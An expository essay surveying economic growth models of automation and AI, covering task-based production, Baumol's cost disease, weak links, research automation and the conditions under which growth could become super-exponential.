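It is well established that growth and income shares stayed stable through a century of mechanisation, which contradicts Zeira's model. In the model, automation raises capital's share of income, α, and with it growth, through the multiplier 1/(1−α). Raising α from one third to two thirds would double income growth from 2% to 4%. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automated fraction of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 72% in 2000, while capital's share fell from 35% to 33% and growth did not rise sharply. Their automation figures are rough because they asked ChatGPT's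 Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over.

One explanation is that people invent new work as machines take over the old, as when railways created jobs for machinists and conductors. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), research can either automate existing tasks or create new ones for people. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces, which discourages further automation and makes it more profitable to create tasks for people. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms still automate everything. Otherwise the two kinds of research balance out, and the fraction of tasks that are automated stays constant. In a plain-language brief on the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that new tasks need not appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

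Jones and Tonetti also argue that if every task is essential, adding a task can reduce output because it creates another possible bottleneck. They therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and treat innovation as new ways to do existing tasks. For example, tilling the soil is the same task whether a farmer uses a hoe, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor.

### Two forces on capital's share

In 2017, Aghion and colleagues offered an explanation that does not need new tasks. They replaced Zeira's Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. With capital spread evenly over the automated fraction β and labour over the remainder,

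Y = [β (K/β)^ρ + (1−β) (L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

In this section, σ measures how easily one task replaces another, rather than how easily machines replace workers, as it did in the earlier sections. A machine is a perfect substitute for a worker within an automated task, but a surplus of threshed grain cannot make up for a shortage of truck drivers. Economists call tasks like these weak links.

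Capital's income divided by labour's income is

(β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Automation raises the first factor, while accumulating machines lowers the second because its exponent is negative when σ is below 1. The table shows both effects for σ = 0.5 and one unit of labour.

| Automated fraction | Capital per worker | Output | Capital's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.67 | 33% | 1.78 |
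| 60% | 2 | 2.94 | 53% | 1.38 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.27 | 18% | 2.68 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 4.17 | 33% | 2.78 |

Automating another tenth of the tasks with the same machines raises output by 10% and lowers wages by 22%. More machines on the same tasks raise wages but lower capital's share, because the output of those tasks becomes abundant and its price falls. Making each machine better or cheaper has the same effect. In the last row, the two changes offset each other's effect on capital's share, leaving it where it started, and output is 56% higher.

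The same offsetting can continue indefinitely. Automation spreads the capital stock over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. When σ is below 1, the concentration of workers matters more, so automation behaves like labour-augmenting technology, the kind that produces steady growth in the Solow-Swan model. The workforce counts for as much as L × (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)) workers would have counted for before automation. If firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, this effective workforce eventually determines growth, at a rate of

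θ/(1−σ)

With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2% a year. If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital's share of income settles at about 35%. Starting from no automation, workers would do only 5% of tasks after 300 years and would still earn around two thirds of all income.

This balance requires that automation be the only form of technical progress and not happen too fast. In the example, if firms automated more than 7.5% of the remaining tasks a year, the effective workforce would grow by more than 15%, the fastest rate at which capital can accumulate. Machines would become the scarce input and capital's share would rise towards 100%. The result also describes a nearly fully automated economy, which no country has. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and X. Liu with showing in 2024 that growth can be balanced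 much earlier if better machines lower capital's share as fast as automation raises it.

In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth accelerated throughout a 150-year period even though automation proceeded at exactly the pace that kept capital's share constant. The simulation assumed that general technology improved by 2% a year. When they instead alternated 30 years of automation with 30-year pauses, they could produce a high capital share together with slow growth, much like the recent United States. They chose the numbers to get that resemblance, so it only shows that the model can produce such a period.

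Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at their historical pace on the tasks they already did. Capital's share in private business would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, and the sector would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. With σ at 0.1 instead of their preferred 0.3, the sector loses 57% of that growth. A greater concern is that the estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgements to measure how fast tasks were automated. If automation was half as fast as those judgements imply, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers, instead of 3.6, and most of the evidence that automation drove past growth disappears.

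### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. This pattern, called Baumol's cost disease, follows from a σ below 1, as does the large share of income that people spent on food when it was scarce.

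In an example economy with two tasks and σ = 0.5, each task initially accounts for half of total spending. The machine task's output grows by 7% a year, and the human task's output stays constant.

| Year | Output of the machine task | Its share of spending | Growth of total output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 3.5% | 1 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 12% | 0.8% | 1.77 |
| 60 | 58 | 2% | 0.1% | 1.97 |

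The machines improve as fast in year 60 as in year 0, but by then people spend very little on what the machines produce. Total output never reaches 2. Something similar may be happening with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power rose enormously.

Automation can postpone the slowdown by moving more tasks into the fast-growing group. Growth therefore depends on how quickly machines take on new tasks relative to how quickly the tasks they already do lose value.

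### Doing some tasks infinitely well

The ceiling in the two-task example has a general formula. Divide all tasks into a group that AI will do infinitely well, with output Y₁, and the rest, with output Y₂:

Y^ρ = a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ

In a competitive economy, each term as a fraction of Y^ρ equals that group's share of total costs. If the first group's share is s, the second term is therefore (1−s)Y^ρ. Now let Y₁ rise without limit. Since ρ is negative, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving

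Y_new^ρ = (1−s) Y^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ, which equals −σ/(1−σ), gives

Y_new / Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of US output, and to all work that a person could do remotely at a computer. They assume that such work makes up half of labour's income, or a third of output.

| Tasks done infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
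|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all labour (a third of output) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the rule of thumb that unlimited software would make people 2% richer, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. At σ = 1, the gain in either row would be infinite, because people could replace every other task with the free one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) attributes the 19% gain to replacing half of all economic inputs, but the calculation replaces only half of labour. Replacing half of all inputs would give 35%.

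A gain of 19% from unlimited accounting, programming, legal advice and design is surprisingly small. The US economy grows that much in nine years at its ordinary rate of 2%.

### What the displaced workers do next

The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. This amounts to assuming that every displaced accountant and programmer stays idle, although half the workforce would be free to do other work.

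At the opposite extreme, all the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the inputs already in use. They made up a fraction s of the total, so the remaining tasks now have 1/(1−s) times as many inputs as before and produce that much more. Multiplying the earlier formula by this factor adds 1 to the exponent:

Y_new / Y = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3, the gain rises from 19% to 78%.

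Intermediate cases depend on what happens to capital. The example economy here is divided equally between cognitive labour, other labour and capital. AI makes cognitive labour unlimited, and the workers who did it move to other work, doubling the labour available there. The next table compares the possibilities. Only the third row changes the tasks that machines already do.

| Response to unlimited cognitive work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
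|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers do nothing | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| They move to other labour tasks, capital stays fixed | 48% | 100% | 368% |
| Freed inputs spread evenly over all remaining tasks | 78% | 125% | 406% |
| Workers move, and capital grows in line with output | 169% | 300% | 1,500% |

The last row describes the long run, since an economy that saves the same fraction of a larger output will build more machines. At σ = 0.3, the gain is nine times the original estimate. If the displaced workers were only half as productive in their new jobs, the gain would still be 102%.

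Wages could fall before they rise. In the second row with σ = 0.3, twice as many people compete to work with the same equipment, and the wage falls by 63%. Once capital has caught up, the wage is 169% above its starting level. The initial fall is probably exaggerated, because firms would hire workers at the lower wage to do some of the jobs that machines had been doing. But the difference between the two rows suggests that wages during the transition would depend heavily on the speed of investment.

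Many programmers could not become good nurses or electricians, and retraining takes time. The 19% figure is still a floor for unlimited cognitive work at σ = 0.3, not a central estimate. The earlier model of steady automation also relies on workers changing tasks. Its effective workforce grows because people leave automated tasks and move into the remaining ones, and it has the same exponent, 1/(1−σ).

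### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three possible futures according to what happens to the last human tasks.

In the first case, machines can never do some essential tasks. Suppose these tasks account for 5% of costs today and AI does everything else infinitely well. If displaced workers stay idle, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are equally productive there, the factor is 72. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Capital's share of income falls to zero because its products are practically free.

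The ceiling may therefore be far away. A 72-fold increase over 50 years would mean growth of almost 9% a year. A permanent human bottleneck still allows a long boom, though not endless acceleration.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck as a task that must either expand without limit or become infinitely valuable at the margin if output is to grow without limit. According to the paper, if computing power is unlimited, human labour persists only where no amount of computing can automate an essential physical task. If computing power is finite, human labour also persists where automating such a task would take a large but finite amount of computing.

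In the second case, machines can do every task by some finite date. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines have some ability even at the hardest task, so rising wages eventually make it worth automating. Output becomes Y = BK, where B is output per unit of capital, and labour no longer limits growth. The growth rate is

g_B + sB − δ

Here s is again the saving rate and g_B is the growth rate of B. If B starts at 0.4, the current US ratio of output to capital, and improves by 3% a year, then an economy with 20% saving and 5% depreciation grows at first by 6% a year. The growth rate reaches 14% after 24 years and 33% after 50. Growth keeps accelerating, but output stays finite at every date unless research is also automated and makes B improve faster and faster. If B stopped improving, growth would be constant, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of AI workers.

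In the third case, people always do some tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero. Growth depends on how fast it shrinks. With σ = 0.3, the historical automation rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business, 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, corresponds to long-run growth of 2.4%. Their estimate for the computer industry, 4.2%, corresponds to long-run growth of 6%. If the automation rate keeps rising, growth accelerates even without full automation. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples of the third case both with and without accelerating growth.

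In several recent models, the outcome also depends on how fast automation advances. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks are poor substitutes and automation improves with data, the automated fraction always tends to 100%. Machines improve quickly enough at the newest automated tasks to outweigh Baumol's cost disease, so production comes to depend entirely on capital. Labour's share of income falls to zero, whereas it stays at about two thirds in the steady case of Aghion and colleagues, even though both economies approach full automation with no fixed date for completing it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar model to AI research and reaches the pessimistic version of the third case, in which the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly and those tasks eventually limit the pace of research. By contrast,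 Davidson and colleagues, as described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), find that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### The weak-links argument

Jones uses the task model to argue that AI could eventually accelerate growth, but only after a long delay. People now have access to 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. A business that designs, manufactures, markets and sells a product can fail at any of these steps. In the talk version of the essay, Jones illustrates this with a chain of 20 links. Making 17 of them infinitely strong can have a modest effect, because the other three still limit what the chain can hold.

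How modest the gain is depends on the same assumption about displaced workers. If the 20 links have equal costs and σ is 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold when the freed inputs stay idle and 15-fold when they move to the three weak links. Adding workers can often strengthen a weak link, but not always.

Jones also cites the steady 2% growth of US incomes through electrification, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. These inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth from slowing, and AI could be the next in the series. This history is good evidence that a transformative technology need not raise the growth rate, but weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly everything, because no earlier technology could. In the task model, a roughly steady rate of automation would produce the steady growth of the past, and the disagreement is about whether AI will change that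 rate.

Weak links also help explain why automation has not eliminated some of the jobs most exposed to it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the parts of the job other than reading scans. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model this mechanism in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026). When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better, which makes each more valuable. Forecasts that just add up the exposed tasks in each job therefore overstate displacement. The mechanism works only while the job has tasks left for a person. Jones expects the wages of ride-hailing drivers to fall, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

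The same argument leads Jones to expect AI's harms to arrive faster than its benefits, because breaking one essential link can stop the whole chain. AI that excels only at software might add little to output but still help someone cripple the financial system.

Critics mostly accept the mathematics and dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. Once machines do every task, σ does indeed have no effect on whether people hold back growth. The formula for steady automation partly supports the reply even before then. Growth is θ/(1−σ), so raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases growth by 60%, while doubling the automation rate θ doubles it.

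In the scenarios Jones presents in his talk, growth also accelerates as machines eliminate the weak links, and in the fastest ones it eventually explodes. The disagreement is about how soon machines will do tasks such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or teaching a kindergarten class. Jones and Tonetti expect people to do these for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that general-purpose robots will arrive around the end of the decade. This prediction extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks to physical work, for which there is much less evidence. The limit to tasks that growth requires is important, because people may always prefer human athletes, for example, and that might not slow the construction of factories and power stations.

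Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points to features that the task model leaves out. In Jones and Tonetti's version, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real firms would direct research at the tasks that hold them back, since those are the most profitable to automate. Investors would also target tasks whose share of spending is rising rapidly. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that investment can expand, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. He also suggests letting people and machines share a task, so that better AI makes a nurse or an electrician more productive without replacing them. Each change would tend to speed up growth, but Coey has not built a model to measure by how much.

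## Automating research across the economy

Automating production can make an economy grow fast, but growth keeps accelerating only if technology keeps improving. In most of the models so far, technology stayed fixed, improved at a rate the modeller chose, or depended on human researchers, and investment cannot increase the number of researchers. If machines could do research, an economy could invest its output in research, as it already does in factories. Better technology would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more research. This feedback loop can accelerate growth or weaken over time, depending on how much each round of investment adds to output.

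### Increasing returns to what investment can buy

Write output as

Y = A K^β

A is total factor productivity (TFP). K is the stock of accumulable inputs, which people can increase by investing output. In this section β is the exponent on K, so 1% more K raises output by β%. While production needs people, β is about 0.35, capital's share of income, and the fixed workforce only affects the scale of output. If machines do all the work in production, β is 1, because a second set of machines can run a second factory and double output.

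Now let a constant share of output pay for machines that do research. In the simplest case λ = 1, so twice the effort brings twice the discoveries, and the idea equation is dA/dt ∝ R A^φ, where ∝ means "is proportional to". It has an easy solution. If Z is all the research effort that the economy has ever carried out, then

A ∝ Z^r, with r = 1/(1−φ)

Substituting this into the production function gives

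Y ∝ Z^r K^β

Investment can raise both Z and K. Doubling both multiplies output by 2^(r+β). If r + β equals 1, output and investment also double, and both stocks keep growing at a constant percentage rate. If r + β is greater than 1, output more than doubles, so investment rises faster than the stocks and their growth rate climbs. If the sum is below 1, investment rises more slowly than the stocks and their growth rate falls.

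The condition for super-exponential growth is therefore

r + β > 1

Economists describe this as increasing returns to accumulable inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu show that, ignoring depreciation, output follows dY/dt ∝ Y^(2−1/d), where d = r + β. In the notation dx/dt = g x^(1+ε), ε equals 1 − 1/d, which is positive exactly when d exceeds 1. In that case, the equation taken literally leads to a singularity.

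Trammell and Korinek reach the same condition without assuming λ = 1. If β is below 1 and capital grows in proportion to output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−β)). Research effort grows in proportion to K, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to

A^(λ/(1−β) − (1−φ))

The exponent is positive when λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1−β, which is the same as r + β > 1.

Increasing returns arise because ideas are nonrival. In a fully automated economy, copying every machine doubles output, and any improvement in the designs raises output further. When β is 1, any positive r makes growth accelerate, though a small r makes the acceleration slow.

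### Research alone, or research and production

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, an estimate that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues derived from the US productivity record. The table shows results for four economies using this value. The last column shows how much the growth rate of the accumulable inputs changes each time their stocks double, ignoring depreciation and population growth.

| Work that machines can do by themselves | Returns to accumulable inputs | Output after these inputs double | Change in their growth rate |
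|---|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | 0.35 | × 1.27 | −36% |
| Research only | 0.35 + 0.32 = 0.67 | × 1.59 | −20% |
| Production only | 1 | × 2 | none |
| Both | 1 + 0.32 = 1.32 | × 2.50 | +25% |

Growth accelerates if both research and production are automated. If only research is automated, growth does not accelerate, because factories still need people and each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Automated research only partly offsets these diminishing returns. In this case, growth in an economy with a constant population would fall from 3% to about 1.6% after 60 years.

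The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. In the fully automated economy ε is 0.24, so output has to rise about 17-fold for the growth rate to double. If growth began at 3% a year, the singularity would be almost 140 years away. If it began at 15%, it would be 27 years away, and if it began at 30%, 14 years. The starting rate depends on what AI workers cost and how much people save, so cheap AI workers matter even in a model where research drives the acceleration.

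Erdil and Besiroglu point out that with r at 0.32, any β above 0.68 is enough for growth to accelerate, so β does not have to be exactly 1. Adding automated research with r = 0.32 to Hanson's model, whose exponents add up to 0.77, would bring the total to 1.09 and make growth accelerate. If the true r is much lower, growth could fail to accelerate in an economy with a β below 1, though cheap AI workers could still make it fast.

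The model also has only one kind of output, so acceleration looks simpler in it than it would in national statistics. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) argues that economists can infer little from theory alone about how full automation would affect GDP growth.

### What research automation could do by itself

Trammell and Korinek draw the same distinction between research and production in the abstract of their survey, now published in the *Annual Review of Economics* (2026). They conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. In their calculation, with r at one third and population growing at rate n, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from n/3 to n/2. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology's growth rate rises from 0.33% to 0.5%.

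Writing technology as labour-augmenting rather than as TFP moves the threshold for research-only acceleration from r = 0.65 to r = 1. The condition is the same in different units, because a 1% rise in labour-augmenting technology raises TFP by only 0.65% when capital's share is 0.35. But the units matter when using a published estimate of r. If the estimate of 0.32 refers to TFP, automating research roughly doubles long-run growth in income per person, from 0.49n to 0.97n. With population growth n of 1% a year, that is still less than 1% a year.

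Growth could be much faster during the transition. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock has doubled roughly every ten months for six years, fast enough to grow tenfold in less than three years. Spending on information-processing equipment is still below 2% of US GDP, so there is room for a large increase even if only a small part of it goes to research.

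Suppose research effort rose tenfold overnight and then stayed constant. With λ = 1 and r = 0.32, TFP growth would jump from 1.3% a year to 13%, but after ten years it would have fallen to 2.6%. Technology would improve by about 68% in that decade, compared with 14% at the old rate. The jump would be smaller if λ were below 1.

This temporary boom could have a permanent effect. Trammell and Korinek argue that machines could in principle do all production work, and that faster research would bring such machines sooner. Research-only automation might then be a stage on the way to full automation rather than a lasting state of the economy. The length of that stage would depend on how hard the remaining production tasks are to automate, especially the physical ones, which the r + β condition does not measure.

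The return to research could also be higher for machines than for people. Trammell and Korinek discuss several reasons:

- A larger research budget now pays for more separate brains, which communicate slowly. A larger AI budget could pay for bigger, better-connected systems, so effort might run into diminishing returns later.
- If new ideas come from combining old ones, people may find ideas harder to get partly because they cannot hold many at once. A large AI model might not have this limit.
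- The average ability of researchers has probably fallen as the profession has grown, and AI developers can avoid that by copying their best system. Ekerdt and Wu, whose estimate the survey cites, put the return to research at about 3/5 once they remove this effect.

A return of 0.6 is surprisingly close to the threshold. If it refers to TFP, automating only research gives a sum of 0.95, and long-run output growth becomes 13 times population growth. If it refers to labour-augmenting technology, the sum is 0.74 and output growth is only 2.5 times population growth. The claim that automating research alone would leave long-run growth modest is therefore much less secure than the claim that automating everything would accelerate it. Some industries, including semiconductors, also show far higher returns than the economy as a whole, which matters if AI research mainly improves the chips and software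 that AI runs on.

### Automating research one task at a time

Research, like production, consists of many tasks. Machines already search libraries, sequence genomes and solve equations, while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Aghion and colleagues apply their task model of production to research, again with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks below 1, so the tasks left to people limit research output.

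A one-off burst of automation then raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the share of research tasks done by machines rises from half to three quarters, each researcher can concentrate on half as many tasks as before. If machines are plentiful, the same number of people can then do the work of four times as many. With r at 0.32, technology ends up 56% above its old path. Growth returns to its former rate because the number of researchers limits progress again.

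Continuous automation can sustain growth. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year, and λ = 1, technology grows in the long run at

g_A = r (θ/(1−σ) + g_S)

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of human researchers. At σ = 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks a year has the same effect as 4% annual growth in the number of researchers, which is close to the growth of research effort that the United States has relied on since 1930. Technology could then keep growing at 1.3% a year with no additional researchers at all. The automated share would approach 100% while growth stayed constant.

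That makes it hard to infer faster growth from the fact alone that AI is automating research. In a 2025 talk on the model, Jones noted that computers and the internet have been taking over research tasks for decades. More automation at the same pace might only keep growth where it is. To raise growth, AI would have to increase θ, the pace of automation. If past automation did contribute to growth, estimates of r that count only human researchers are too high, because they attribute all the progress to people when some of it came from machines.

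Once machines can do every research task, the equation for technological progress no longer includes human researchers. Aghion and colleagues combine dA/dt = K A^φ with an output of Y = AL, so that labor L still does all the production. Capital K grows along with technology A, so dA/dt becomes roughly proportional to A^(1+φ). If φ is positive, the result is a singularity, even though production is not automated.

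This result differs from the research-only case in the table only because φ has a different value. With λ = 1, a positive φ means an r above 1. If r is a third, φ is −2, and the same equation produces slowing growth. Aghion and colleagues accept that much of the evidence points to low values of φ. They distinguish two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute, which may not hold back an AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person. The other is that people make the easy discoveries first. They argue that AI might make researchers better at finding ideas but would not change which ideas are there to be found.

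A singularity can even occur while people still do some of the work in both research and production, but only if tasks are better substitutes. Aghion and colleagues show this for σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. Let machines do a fraction m of research tasks, so that only this part of the return to research comes from accumulable inputs. The condition becomes

m r + β > 1

With r = 0.32, growth becomes super-exponential once machines do about 76% of the tasks in both production and research. If they do only half of the research tasks, they need to do 84% of the production tasks.

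The published proof of this result contained a mistake. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, and presents a more elegant one that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. The result still holds, but it depends on the elasticity σ being 1. When σ is below 1, no fixed fraction short of 100% is enough, because the tasks left to humans eventually limit growth. The 76% figure is therefore a poor guide to when growth might take off.

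### If research effort is not the bottleneck

All of these results depend on the semi-endogenous model, in which ideas get harder to find and a shortage of researchers limits progress. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, this model implies that the developed world already grows about as fast as it can, and that automation would accelerate growth dramatically by relieving the shortage. Other theories offer different explanations for why productivity growth has not risen with the number of researchers, including that extra researchers may have made little difference.

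Automating research may raise growth only up to a limit, possibly because experiments have to be done in sequence. Trammell and Korinek model this with a growth rate that rises with research effort but can never exceed a ceiling. Automation moves the economy closer to the ceiling, after which adding machines barely raises growth. The usual estimates of r cannot rule this out because they measure only the ratio λ/(1−φ), where λ reflects how much research speeds up with more effort and 1−φ reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. A ratio of one third could come from moderate values of both or from values of both close to zero. Faster computers might raise the ceiling, but nobody knows by how much.

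Other theories emphasise incentives. A company that invents a better product earns profits only until a rival invents something better still. If AI made inventions arrive faster, each might earn money so briefly that companies would stop paying for them. In an example by Aghion and colleagues, an innovation takes two steps. Machines speed up the first, but people must do the second, and rivals' faster progress makes that human work less profitable, so growth can end up slower than it was before AI.

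Trammell and Korinek add that many models of this kind already use capital as the only research input and still do not predict explosive growth, because incentives rather than resources limit research in them. This is a serious objection to the claim that automating research is enough to accelerate growth. It is less convincing as an argument for a permanent limit, because governments pay for research without needing a monopoly, and a company that expects to make the next several inventions itself loses less when one replaces another.

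Even a strict limit on the speed of research would not prevent growth from accelerating if machines also did all the production. Steady improvement in technology would then be enough to keep raising the growth rate, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of full automation. The theories therefore disagree most about an economy that has automated research but not production.

### How much research output depends on computing

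The theory needs a measure of how much machines already contribute to research. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated this contribution for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. They collected data on 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Their main estimates use 96 models that classify images and 40 that locate objects in them.

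For each model, they compared three things:

- Progress is the improvement over the models that the literature of the time treated as the standard to beat. Their scale gives extra weight to gains near perfection, so that going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%.
- Computing capital is the number of calculations in the final training run, in which the model learns from its data.
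- Human capital is the skill of the research team. The authors trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the team's earlier record, and made it compress that record into a single number. The number predicted these outcomes four to five times as well as the usual measures, such as earlier citations.

They then estimated a Cobb-Douglas idea equation, comparing models from the same year so that general progress in the field would not distort the result. Across both tasks, 1% more computing was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% more progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% more. In a competitive market, these exponents imply that computing should receive between 29% and 44% of a research budget, depending on the task and the specification. Capital's share is usually below 20% in American science and engineering, and was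 about 6% in academic research in those fields in 2020.

Besiroglu and colleagues use the higher share in a growth model and calculate that US productivity growth would rise to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year if all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision. That is 1.7 to 2 times the 1.2% average from 1948 to 2021. Computing power can grow with the economy while the number of researchers cannot, so giving computing power more weight in research permanently raises growth.

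The estimates of computing's share are better supported than the growth forecast. In their model, technology grows at r n/(1 − m r), where r is the return to research, m is capital's share of research and n is population growth. They did not estimate φ from the vision data but set it at 0.5, in line with a survey of earlier studies. Together with their other values, this implies an r of about 1.3, four times the estimate for the US economy. With m at 0.37 and n at 1%, the formula gives growth of 2.4%. If r were a third, as estimated for the US, raising m from 0.10 to 0.37 would speed up technology growth by only about a tenth. The predicted doubling of growth therefore comes mainly from the assumed return to research.

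The estimates were robust to dropping random groups of observations and to grouping the models into shorter or longer periods. The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers was around 1, which supports the Cobb-Douglas form over the range of the data. The data include no research done without people, so they cannot show whether machines could take over the last human tasks.

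Computing is also unusually useful in computer vision, which has plenty of labelled images and clear scores, whereas a laboratory studying proteins may have to produce each data point at great expense. Computing may have been used best in the papers that report it, which would exaggerate its estimated effect. But the data leave out trial runs, and the resulting noise probably biases the estimate downwards.

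The study appeared in *Research Policy* in 2024. Trammell and Korinek cite it for the substantial and accelerating rise in capital's share of AI research. The effect has not yet appeared in the wider economy. They mention work in progress by one of them that extends Nordhaus's tests to 2025 and still finds, as he did, that growth is not rising. This does not refute Besiroglu and colleagues, whose forecast was conditional on deep learning spreading through all of research, but their growth figures remain a projection from two benchmarks.

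### The argument from long-run history

People were once an accumulable input too, because for most of history the food supply limited population. A better plough or a new crop led to more people rather than a lasting rise in income per person, so population grew roughly in proportion to output. More people then had more ideas. Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993 to explain why population growth had accelerated over a million years.

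As Trammell and Korinek point out, his model has the same structure as full automation, with people in place of machines. Output is A L^β times a fixed amount of land, and the population L grows in proportion to output. Growth accelerates if r + β exceeds 1. The feedback from output to population ended with the demographic transition, when richer families stopped having more children. Output could then rise without producing more researchers. AI would restore the feedback if investment could buy workers and researchers, and machines can multiply much faster than people.

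This account fits three broad patterns that Erdil and Besiroglu list. Growth sped up while technology limited population. It stopped accelerating in the mid-20th century, as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. Its highest long-run rates have been close to the highest rates of population growth, at around 3% a year. These patterns are a useful check on the model because economists usually estimate r from recent decades, long after the acceleration happened.

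The check is imprecise. If land earned a third of income in a farming economy, β was about two thirds, and adding the modern estimate of r = 0.32 gives a sum of 0.99, which puts the pre-industrial world almost exactly on the threshold. A slightly lower land share or a higher return to research would produce the acceleration, and a slightly higher land share would prevent it. The historical record can therefore support the general mechanism, but it doesn't confirm the numbers.

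The data are also poor. Nobody counted the world's population 10,000 years ago, and estimates of ancient output are even more speculative. Citing work by Ben Garfinkel and David Roodman, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that there is reasonable debate about how reliable the figures are and how closely models of gradual acceleration fit them. With so few reliable data points, a smoothly accelerating curve is hard to distinguish from long periods of steady growth separated by a few jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Jumps would suggest that particular inventions or social changes mattered more than a continuous feedback between population and ideas.

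Many economic historians consider institutions, such as secure property rights, more fundamental to growth than population size. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore less confident that a larger workforce, human or artificial, would be enough to accelerate growth. They still find the increasing-returns argument persuasive without the historical evidence, because it follows from two claims about the present: machines could replace people in both production and research, and everyone can use the same idea at once. History adds some support for the feedback loop, but the case for acceleration depends much more on whether machines can do all the work.

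## Feedback between software, hardware and output

The condition r + β > 1 treats technology as a single stock with a single return to research. This describes AI poorly, because AI needs software, chips to run it on and money to buy the chips. Better software speeds up research on both software and chips, and better chips allow companies to run more AI researchers. Both raise output, and higher output pays for more chips. A feedback loop that would fade by itself can therefore continue when the other loops reinforce it.

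### The feedback matrix

Take two stocks, the efficiency of AI software and the performance of chips. Four numbers describe how they affect each other. Each is the percentage by which the yearly addition to one stock grows when one of the stocks rises by 1%. The numbers here are invented:

| | Software rises by 1% | Hardware rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to software | +0.6% | +0.5% |
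| Yearly addition to hardware | +0.5% | +0.5% |

This table is a feedback matrix. With any number of stocks, its entries are

M_ij = d log(dX_i/dt) / d log X_j

where X_i is the stock that grows and X_j is the stock that speeds it up. In the example, software's effect on itself is 0.6 and hardware's is 0.5. Both are below 1, so progress in either one would slow down if the other stood still.

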